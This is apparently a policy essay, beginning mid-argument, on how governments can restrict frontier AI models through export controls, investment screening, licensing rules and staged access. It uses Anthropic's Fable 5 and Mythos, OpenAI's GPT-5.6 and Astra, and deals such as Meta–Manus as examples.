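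Some observers suspected a personal motive. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the supply-chain designation, celebrated the order. Retaliation is possible, but it does not easily explain why Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, while the supply-chain dispute continued.

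### Asking Congress for a proper power

Many critics of the order thought the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic itself has said so, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this power in an essay published a few days before the letter arrived. These critics objected that Commerce had acted without tests, thresholds or a public process.

The Atlantic Council proposed the most specific alternative. CAISI would review models for safety, and BIS could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. To suspend public access to a model already in use, the government would have to find broad and continuing harm and tell the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. Orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence.

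The proposal would have required a written reason in June, which is a clear improvement. But the test of continuing harm seems too strict. An official who learned that a model could help shut down power grids would have to wait until someone had used it for that, even though governments most need to act early in such cases. The FRONTIER Act's test of imminent catastrophic risk is better suited to these cases.

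The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can trigger enforcement. The same risk applies to companies' reports about each other. Amazon's researchers did useful work when they tested a partner's product and found a weakness, but their finding led to a global shutdown. Other companies that find weaknesses may therefore be more careful about whom they tell.

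### Allies and dependence

The order applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian intelligence officer. It even covered Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped make Fable 5 safer by testing its safeguards before launch. Axios reported that the loss of the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The think tank CEPA wrote that the decision had hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

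Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argued that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, because it may have reflected a real, if badly handled, security concern. He is probably right about the intention, but a government planning its hospitals' software has to consider that it could happen again, whatever the motive. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues, as RUSI does, that strict controls drive buyers to other suppliers, and adds that buyers will accept worse technology if they have to. This loss of buyers is hard to measure and continues after the order ends.

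A licence requirement limited to the countries named in the military intelligence rule would have avoided most of this damage. But it would have been easier to evade, because a Russian agency can rent a server in Germany and pay through a shell company. Checking the identity of customers who make unusually heavy use of a model's cyber abilities would address this evasion more directly than a ban on foreigners.

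### Is using a model an export?

Export law could apply to a hosted model's weights, its answers, or access to the running system. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the law best, but the order targeted access.

| Object of control | Who would be affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign buyers, and foreign employees who handle the weights | Officials have to show that the weights are "technology" needed for some other item |
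| Answers | Foreigners who receive certain dangerous answers | Officials have to say which answers, and which controlled items they help with |
| Access | Every foreign user | BIS has long advised that remote use of software is not an export |

That advice is a serious obstacle for the government. Mayer Brown lists three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have widely relied on and that were still on the agency's website after the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's replies, not its weights or source code.

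The government's best answer is that a foreign laboratory that collects enough replies may eventually get much of what the weights contain through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run but people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should likewise not make a chatbot's reply a release of technology.

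The comparison is good but not perfect, because distillation may be cheaper and more useful to a competitor than reverse engineering. But distillation requires a very large number of requests, so the risk could justify volume limits and identity checks for heavy users. It would hardly justify banning ordinary uses, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

Congress has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pushed for the bill. This doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have, but a challenger could cite it against BIS in court.

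BIS has since gone further with its November 2026 rule, which requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units on the agency's scale of chip performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule ties the restriction to a physical chip, which BIS can clearly control when it leaves the country, and treats a later change in the chip's use as a new transfer. WilmerHale still doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule. A model hosted on a server in Virginia gives BIS no similar basis for control, because only the model's answers leave the country.

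A company that wanted to raise these points in court would be at a disadvantage, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the statute under which American courts usually review agencies. It would have to show that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that an order was arbitrary or poorly reasoned.

### Published information

The export regulations do not cover published software and technology. This is why the 2025 rule exempted open-weight models, and why a licence requirement for downloading Alibaba's Qwen, for example, would make no sense.

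The Harvard essay suggests that the exception might have helped Anthropic too, because it covers widely disseminated software. This seems doubtful because, although many people had used Fable 5, nobody outside the company had received a copy. The exception would be a much stronger defence for a developer that had already released its model's weights.

BIS could try to exclude open weights from the exception. It similarly keeps some published encryption software under the regulations until the publisher notifies the government. Notification is a small burden, but requiring a licence to publish would restrict people from publishing their own work, and the government's experience with encryption in the 1990s suggests that courts might object.

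### Encryption code and free speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s and wanted to publish it. The government told him he would need an export licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that source code is protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. But the court soon withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding.

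Other courts were less sympathetic. Philip Karn, an engineer, got permission to export a book of encryption source code but not a disk containing the same code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington rejected Karn's free-speech claim because the government was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas in it. In 2000 another appeals court agreed with Peter Junger, a law professor, that source code is protected speech, but said the government has more room to regulate code because it performs functions as well as expressing ideas.

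The controls ended mainly because the administration changed its mind under pressure from companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors. These cases helped, and free-speech advocates often remember them as a victory over the government, but the legal question was still unresolved when the change in policy made it moot.

Model weights would be harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program. The appeals judges stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and they did not extend their reasoning to object code. People don't write weights by hand and can't understand them by reading a page of them. Researchers do study weights to find out how models work, so publishing them has some scientific value, but a court could protect the researchers' papers without protecting the weights.

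A ban on access raises a different free-speech issue, because Americans have a right to receive information as well as to express it, and people ask models about medicine, law and politics. An order aimed at software flaws restricts far more speech than it needs to if it also stops millions of people from getting answers about everything else. This argument is probably stronger for American users who lost access than for foreigners abroad, to whom the First Amendment mostly does not apply. The government would reply that Anthropic, not the order, cut off Americans, which is technically true.

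### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, goes much further than export law. It restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment the information exists, no matter who produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who works out part of a bomb design at home, without seeing any government document, arguably may not share it.

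A government could apply the same idea to AI. Congress might declare that the weights of any model with certain abilities are restricted from the moment training produces them. The developer would then need permission to sell or publish them, or even to show them to uncleared staff. This would fix a weakness of export control, which applies only when something reaches a foreigner. It would also cover open release.

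The only well-known court test of the act is not very encouraging. In 1979 the government got an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had put it together largely from unclassified sources and interviews. A newspaper then printed similar information from someone else, and the government dropped the case about six months after it began. No appeals court decided whether the act's strictest reading is constitutional.

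The precedent is an imperfect fit for AI. In 1946 the government employed most of the people who knew how to build a bomb, and the information had few other uses. Today, private companies train the models, many of their researchers are foreign, and a model that finds software flaws can also write code and answer homework questions. Rozenshtein warns that even an ordinary control on weights could keep some of Anthropic's staff from working on the problems that worry the government. Treating weights as born secret would create the same staffing problem for every developer at once.

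A narrower version is more defensible. The existing act may already restrict a model's detailed answer about the design of a nuclear weapon, whoever asked for it. Congress could add a few equally specific subjects, such as methods for making a particular pathogen more transmissible, and require developers to stop their models from giving detailed answers about them. This would restrict only information with few legitimate uses, without restricting the weights.

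### Which arguments courts have tested

No court has decided whether using a hosted model is an export. The best chance so far was a lawsuit that Legion LegalTech filed in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued that the order exceeded the export control statute. Legion also argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from a separate law on emergency economic powers. Commerce did not rely on that law, so this was probably one of Legion's weaker arguments.

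Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion might have been able to continue, because American courts sometimes hear a case after the harm has ended if the government could repeat the harm and each episode would end before a court could rule. The right reserved in Lutnick's final letter would have helped Legion make this argument. But a small company has little reason to pay for a constitutional case about a product it can use again. Anthropic never sued over the order. It had more to gain from negotiating, and a lawsuit would almost certainly have taken longer than 18 days.

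The free-speech arguments have had only slightly more success. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech, but let the company raise its users' right to receive that output. No court has ruled on whether weights are speech or whether an open release falls under the old encryption cases. The two rulings on Anthropic's supply-chain designation addressed a retaliation claim and reached opposite results, but they were about what the Pentagon may buy and from whom.

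Commerce could therefore send the same letter to another developer, whose lawyers would have no ruling to rely on. They could cite the three old BIS opinions, the unpassed bill and a withdrawn judgment from 1999, but would probably still advise the company to comply first.

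## Restricting company sales and exclusive licences

Export rules apply only when a model reaches a foreigner, but control of a model can also pass from one domestic company to another. A buyer can purchase the developer, take a minority stake with special rights, or get an exclusive licence. It can also take a non-exclusive licence and hire the team that built the model.

### The company Microsoft did not buy

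A law that banned only the sale of AI developers would not have covered Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the start-up that made the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Microsoft increased Inflection's credit line and agreed to temporarily lend back some of the engineers it had hired.

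None of these agreements transferred Inflection's shares. A ban on exclusive licences would not have blocked them either, because Inflection remained free to license its models to others. But it no longer had the people who could improve them, and the CMA noted that this technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development.

The CMA could review the deal because British merger law covers business activities, even when no legal entity changes hands. It concluded that a team with the right know-how can count as a business even without other assets. It cleared the deal because Pi had few British users and competitors could easily copy its features. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection was too small to meet the EU's thresholds.

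American regulators are still deciding how to treat such deals. At the end of 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence from the AI chipmaker Groq, and hired Groq's chief executive and most of its engineers. Groq did not file the agreement for antitrust review, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid scrutiny. It might impose a fine but would probably not undo the deal, according to sources in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. These deals don't always leave the licensor without a working business. Nvidia points out that Groq is still a separate company, and Groq was raising another $350 million in August 2026.

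The size of a minority stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives. An investor with 9% of the shares and a veto over new releases has more control over a model than one with 30% and no vote. The test in British law is whether the investor has "material influence" over the company's policy. The law firm Weil explains that a distribution agreement could create such influence if the developer comes to depend on it. The Competition and Markets Authority found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, largely because Anthropic could also buy computing power and sell its models elsewhere.

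A transfer rule for a designated model should therefore cover anyone who would get its weights, exclusive rights to it, a veto over its release, or most of its technical team. The rule should apply to hiring only when the new employer also makes a deal with the developer, so that engineers can change jobs freely. A rich competitor could then recruit the team one person at a time, but would not get the weights.

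### Investment screening, step by step

Governments already screen some investments and can block purchases that threaten national security. US screening covers only foreign investors, so it would not apply if Google bought Anthropic. The UK's National Security and Investment Act covers British buyers too. EU countries mainly screen investors from outside the EU.

**Notification.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, relies mostly on voluntary notification. Filing is compulsory for some investments by foreign governments and for some deals involving technology that the investor would need an export licence to receive. Because the export control list no longer has an entry for model weights, a developer's weights may not make filing compulsory.

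CFIUS can still review a purchase that gives a foreign buyer control. It can also review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical secrets. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among the investors in the $122 billion that OpenAI raised by March 2026. Whether CFIUS can review a stake like this depends more on the rights the investor gets than on the price.

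In the UK, a buyer needs approval before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas. AI is one of them, but the 2021 regulations cover only AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. They would clearly cover the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary flaw-finding model, but might not cover the developer of an ordinary chatbot.

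The EU's 2019 regulation on screening foreign investment lets governments take AI into account but does not require them to screen investments. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen investments in certain areas, including AI, after an 18-month transition.

CFIUS has 45 days for a first review of a deal and usually another 45 for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. British ministers have 30 working days, then 30 more if they want a full assessment, and they can extend that assessment by another 45. A difficult case can therefore take 15 weeks in the United States and 21 in the UK, and longer if the parties refile or officials ask for more information. In the EU, the national government runs the review, and the Commission and other member states can comment.

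Officials often approve a deal with conditions. For example, they might let a foreign group buy a developer provided that only local citizens can handle the model weights and a government-approved director oversees security. The developer can log every access to the weights, which makes such conditions easier to check, but someone has to keep checking for as long as the buyer owns the company.

**Blocking or unwinding a deal.** The US president can block a deal or force a sale after it has closed. In 2019, under pressure from CFIUS, the Chinese company Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr, an American dating app it had finished buying the year before. In the UK, a deal that skipped compulsory approval is legally void, and ministers can call in other deals for review for up to five years. In the EU, only the national government can block a purchase, and the Commission's advice is not binding.

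British screening also covers intellectual property. The first deal that ministers blocked under the act, in July 2022, was a licence for image-sensing technology from the University of Manchester to a company in Beijing. CFIUS generally can't review a licence that isn't part of an investment. In 2018 Congress considered giving it more power over technology transfers but left most of them to export controls. A foreign company that licensed an American model's weights, without buying shares or hiring staff, might therefore not need approval from CFIUS or under export controls.

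### China's review of Manus

China recently unwound Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as web research with little human help, after the deal had closed. Manus's developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after a funding round led by the American investor Benchmark. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a New York Times report that the company's development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale.

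Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025, for a reported $2 billion. Several Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January. Meta nevertheless completed it and added Manus's technology to some of its products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In March the authorities restricted two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

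On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The commission's one-line statement did not mention Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes the order as the first publicly confirmed use of China's security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

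The decision did not explain why China had jurisdiction. An analysis published by Chambers notes that the deal appeared to take place outside China, between an American buyer and a Singaporean company. IBTimes UK reports that Beijing treats technology developed in China by Chinese teams as a domestic asset, wherever the holding company is registered. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) says foreign investors must file before they complete the purchase of a domestic business, so on that view Meta should have filed.

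Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). Manus told some customers in August to back up their data, and the separation temporarily interrupted access. Manus resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September, the state-run Global Times reported in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Its ownership was still unsettled, and Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

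The order had a real effect, but separating the two businesses took four months, and Meta's engineers could not unlearn what they had seen. These problems would be much worse for a model with dangerous capabilities, because a buyer can copy the weights in hours. The review has to finish before the buyer gets access, and the buyer should not be able to copy the weights while deciding whether to make an offer.

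The block may also discourage founders from starting companies in China. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said they would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Some may start elsewhere, which would harm China more than losing one company. A source told the Financial Times that the order was partly a warning against similar deals and partly leverage before a US–China summit, so companies have to guess which future deals Beijing would accept. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for the decision would have reduced this uncertainty.

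### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft has had rights to OpenAI's models since 2020, and the terms show how much the meaning of "exclusive" can vary. In September that year, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, then the world's largest language model. OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" when it announced the deal, and told customers they could still use GPT-3 through its API. Other companies could build products on the model, but a competing cloud company could not get a copy to run itself.

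By October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. A new agreement that month kept its exclusive rights until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable work better than people. Until then, OpenAI could generally sell API access only through Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft (2025) also described other terms:

- Microsoft's rights to models and products lasted until 2032, even after AGI, and apparently included the weights.
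- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods ended in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel confirmed AGI.
- OpenAI could serve American national security customers through any cloud.
- OpenAI could release some open-weight models.

The AGI clause made the length of Microsoft's exclusive rights depend on when AGI was declared. OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which is presumably why they agreed to use a panel. A law that limits exclusive licences should set a fixed end date instead.

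The current terms date from 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) says that Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress.

OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. If a designated model leads the field for only six months, a six-week head start would give one cloud company about a quarter of that time without competition. A ban on exclusive licences would need to cover head starts too, or companies could use them to keep much of the advantage of exclusivity.

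Microsoft has still earned a lot from OpenAI since the exclusivity ended. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total. OpenAI had already promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, so this revenue doesn't show that exclusivity was worthless.

Merger law did little to limit the exclusive rights while they lasted. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) ended in March 2025 with a finding that the partnership did not qualify for review. The CMA considered the exclusive licence relevant, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, but also found that OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for computing power. The test in British merger law is whether control has changed, so it is poorly suited to a partnership in which one company has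 had a similar degree of influence for years.

### What the FTC found inside the partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, using its power to demand documents. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), Microsoft had publicly reported investing $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had publicly reported investing $8 billion and $2.55 billion, respectively, in Anthropic.

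The developers had to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services, which the FTC's staff called "circular spending". Anthropic, for example, committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. The investors also received rights to be consulted and, in some cases, a share of revenue.

At least one agreement effectively stopped a developer from releasing a model on its own API before it was available on its partner's cloud. It also prevented the developer from offering its direct customers a substantially better model. Even without an exclusive licence, the cloud company could be sure that nobody would have a substantially better version.

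The staff also found that the investors received information from their partners. One cloud company received weekly revenue figures, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. A cloud company can therefore learn a lot about a competitor in which it owns no voting shares. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work alone.

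The report warned that such partnerships could limit other developers' access to chips and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive information that competitors lack. It did not conclude that any company had broken the law. Ferguson voted to publish the findings, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he objected to these warnings as speculation from a short study of three partnerships. His criticism is fair for the wider industry, but it does not affect the evidence about the contracts. Ferguson, who now leads the FTC, said in January 2026 that the agency was examining whether companies structure licence-and-hire deals to avoid review.

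### Conditions on public money

American law already limits how universities and companies can license some inventions made with federal funding. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, they can usually keep the patents, but the government can use the inventions for free. A university or small business can't grant an exclusive right to use or sell such an invention in the United States unless the licensee agrees to manufacture the resulting products substantially there. The funding agency can waive this condition if domestic manufacture isn't commercially feasible, or if the owner tried and failed to find a licensee who would accept it.

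The agency also has "march-in rights". It can require the owner or exclusive licensee to license the invention to others on reasonable terms if:

- nobody is taking effective steps to bring the invention into use;
- the owner or licensee is not reasonably meeting health or safety needs;
- the owner or licensee is not meeting federal requirements for public use;
- an exclusive licensee has broken the manufacturing condition.

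The rules are stricter when the government owns the patent. Before granting an exclusive licence, an agency must normally announce the proposal publicly and find that exclusivity is a reasonable and necessary incentive for investment.

By 2025 no agency had used its march-in rights, despite several petitions, mostly over drug prices. That August, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use them against Harvard during the administration's wider dispute with the university. Officials can therefore apply pressure by threatening to force licensing, even if they never do so, much as with the export letters.

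These rules do not fit model weights well. Bayh-Dole covers inventions that are or may be patentable. A new training method might qualify, but the weights are numbers produced by a computation, and developers normally protect them as trade secrets. A patent describes the invention publicly, so a new licensee can use it straight away, but a licensee of secret weights also needs a copy of the file. "Manufacture" is also ambiguous for a model that a company trains in Texas and runs on servers in Ireland.

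Federal rules on software and data are a better starting point. Contracts often give the government broad rights to use software developed with its money, though the terms vary by agency and do not necessarily give anyone else access. The most reliable approach is to name the weights in the funding contract. The contract could require the developer to deliver a copy to a secure public laboratory, offer researchers hosted access at cost, and get the agency's consent before granting any exclusive licence. These terms would bind only developers who accept public money, and a developer with rich private investors may refuse it.

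### Rules for a designated model

For models without public funding, a legislature would have to impose restrictions directly. The table compares four such restrictions, using the cloud company's offer to buy an exclusive licence to Kestrel as the example.

| Rule | Effect on the offer | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of transfers | The cloud company gets no access until officials have reviewed the deal | Misuse by the current owner | Delay and fewer possible buyers |
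| Ban on exclusivity | The cloud company can have a licence, but others can too | A developer that chooses not to license anyone else | Less money from partners who want an advantage |
| Equal-terms access | Every qualified defender gets the same hosted service and price | A price that is too high for everyone | Continuous supervision of prices and service |
| Compulsory licensing | The developer must license Kestrel to others for a reasonable fee | Licensees without the skill to run or improve it | Weaker incentives, and more copies to steal |

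Prior approval costs investors most when the government would refuse the only likely buyer. Suppose investors think a start-up has a 30% chance of being sold for $2 billion, so the prospect of a sale is worth $600 million to them. If officials would refuse one sale in five and nobody else would buy, the value falls to $480 million. If a second buyer would always pay $1.5 billion, it falls only to $570 million. But few companies can afford a leading AI developer, and regulators often worry about the ones that can. A short deadline and early, informal advice on which buyers are acceptable would reduce the cost.

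A ban on exclusivity could make it harder to pay for training. Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI while holding privileged rights, and might have offered less without them. However, Amazon and Google both invested heavily in Anthropic even though each had to share access with a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic were already leading developers, and a weaker one may have little to offer investors except exclusivity. This is a good reason to apply the ban only to designated models and to allow narrow exceptions, such as a carmaker's exclusive right to use a model in dashboards, which gives the carmaker little power over anyone else.

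Equal-terms access would give everyone the kind of guarantee that the FTC found investors had negotiated for themselves. The rule should still allow volume discounts that reflect real savings. A cloud company that owned the developer could get round the rule by having the developer charge it and its competitors the same very high price, since its own payment would stay within the group. The regulator would therefore need to examine the developer's costs, which would be slow and contentious.

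Compulsory licensing is the harshest of these rules, because developers might not spend a billion dollars on a model that they could be forced to license to competitors. Ferguson also warned that regulating AI too early could push development to hostile countries. The historical evidence is more encouraging. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced Bell, the American telephone monopoly, to license its existing patents without royalties. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that innovation by other companies then increased for a long time, but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still exclude competitors.

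Bell's case is only a partial guide to AI. The settlement covered patents that Bell already had, so it is weak evidence of how much a company invests when it expects to have to share future work. Sharing transistor patents was also far less dangerous than sharing the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks. For a model like Kestrel, hosted access for defenders is still the better choice. Compulsory licensing makes more sense for a harmless model that essential services depend on, if its developer goes bankrupt or refuses to keep it running. The licence should include the weights, the software needed to run them, and a few months of help from the engineers who know how the model works.

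## Limiting public access

A government can decide who may use a developer's models without changing who owns the developer. Anthropic withheld a model from the public on its own initiative in April 2026. By July, according to press reports, US officials were deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Six levels of access

| Level | Who can use the model | What they can do | Can the developer reverse it? |
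|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Anything, often with the safeguards off | Yes |
| Government only | The developer and selected agencies | Test the model, and perhaps use it | Yes, unless an agency holds a copy of the weights |
| Trusted partners | Named organisations | Agreed tasks, such as checking their own software | Yes, but partners keep what they have found |
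| Verified users | People who prove who they are and why they need it | Sensitive work with some safeguards removed | Yes, one account at a time |
| Public with safeguards | Anyone | Most tasks, but the model should refuse dangerous ones | Yes, though people who rely on it lose a service |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Anything, including removing the safeguards | No |

A developer can give different users different levels of access to the same model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, it planned to make the model public but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic offers the same model with different safeguards. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, the public version,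 Fable 5.1, declines high-risk requests about hacking and biology or passes them to another Claude model, while vetted organisations can make such requests to Mythos 5.1.

Splitting a model this way is usually better than withholding all of it, since most people never need to break into a computer. But the safeguards have to distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's, and the two can be worded identically.

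Withdrawing access does not undo what people have already done with it. A partner keeps its list of the model's flaws, and a competitor may have collected enough replies to train an imitation. The developer can still stop further use at every level of access except open release. Britain's AI Security Institute describes the risk of misuse from open release of a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible". A developer that is unsure what its model can do therefore has good reason to start with narrow access and widen it in steps.

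### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), and expected other models to gain similar abilities before long.

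By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos, which rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Security experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were serious, which suggests that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 confirmed repairs out of 1,596 reports.

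Anthropic pointed out that many of the reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But it acknowledged a shortage of people. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design the fixes.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched, that Anthropic was withholding the details, and that Mythos was no better at finding flaws than other models. The complaint about patching is fair for open-source software but not for companies such as Mozilla that fixed their own code. The claim about Mythos is harder to accept, because in AISI's tests it was the first model to complete both simulated attacks on computer networks.

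Withholding details of a flaw is normal while it is unpatched. Researchers usually wait to publish them until 90 days after finding the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. Under that convention, Anthropic's secrecy about flaws found by 22 May should have ended by 20 August.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

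In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. The new safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June. But Anthropic's updates in May and June had not said what the safeguards had to achieve, so outsiders could not tell whether the conditions for ending the restriction had been met. A restriction is easier to trust if the developer publishes those conditions when the restriction begins.

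### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the model.

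Accounts differ on who chose the partner companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, while TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the government was deciding case by case. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and contrasted the arrangement with the June order against Anthropic.

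OpenAI agreed to the request because it saw this as the quickest way to a broad release, but said that this should not become the normal process because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. The White House cleared the model after technical tests, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The thirteen-day delay gave officials more time to test the model but left software makers very little time to fix anything.

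Astra launched more widely than GPT-5.6, although it was much more capable. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below its "critical" level of cyber risk, which Astra reached. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, whereas the strongest version of GPT-5.6 never did. One explanation for the wider launch is that OpenAI had learned to restrict particular abilities rather than the whole model, which would be an improvement.

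The government's role grew in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a CNBC report that the administration was using a programme called Gold Eagle to choose who could access new Anthropic and OpenAI models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's partners itself, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

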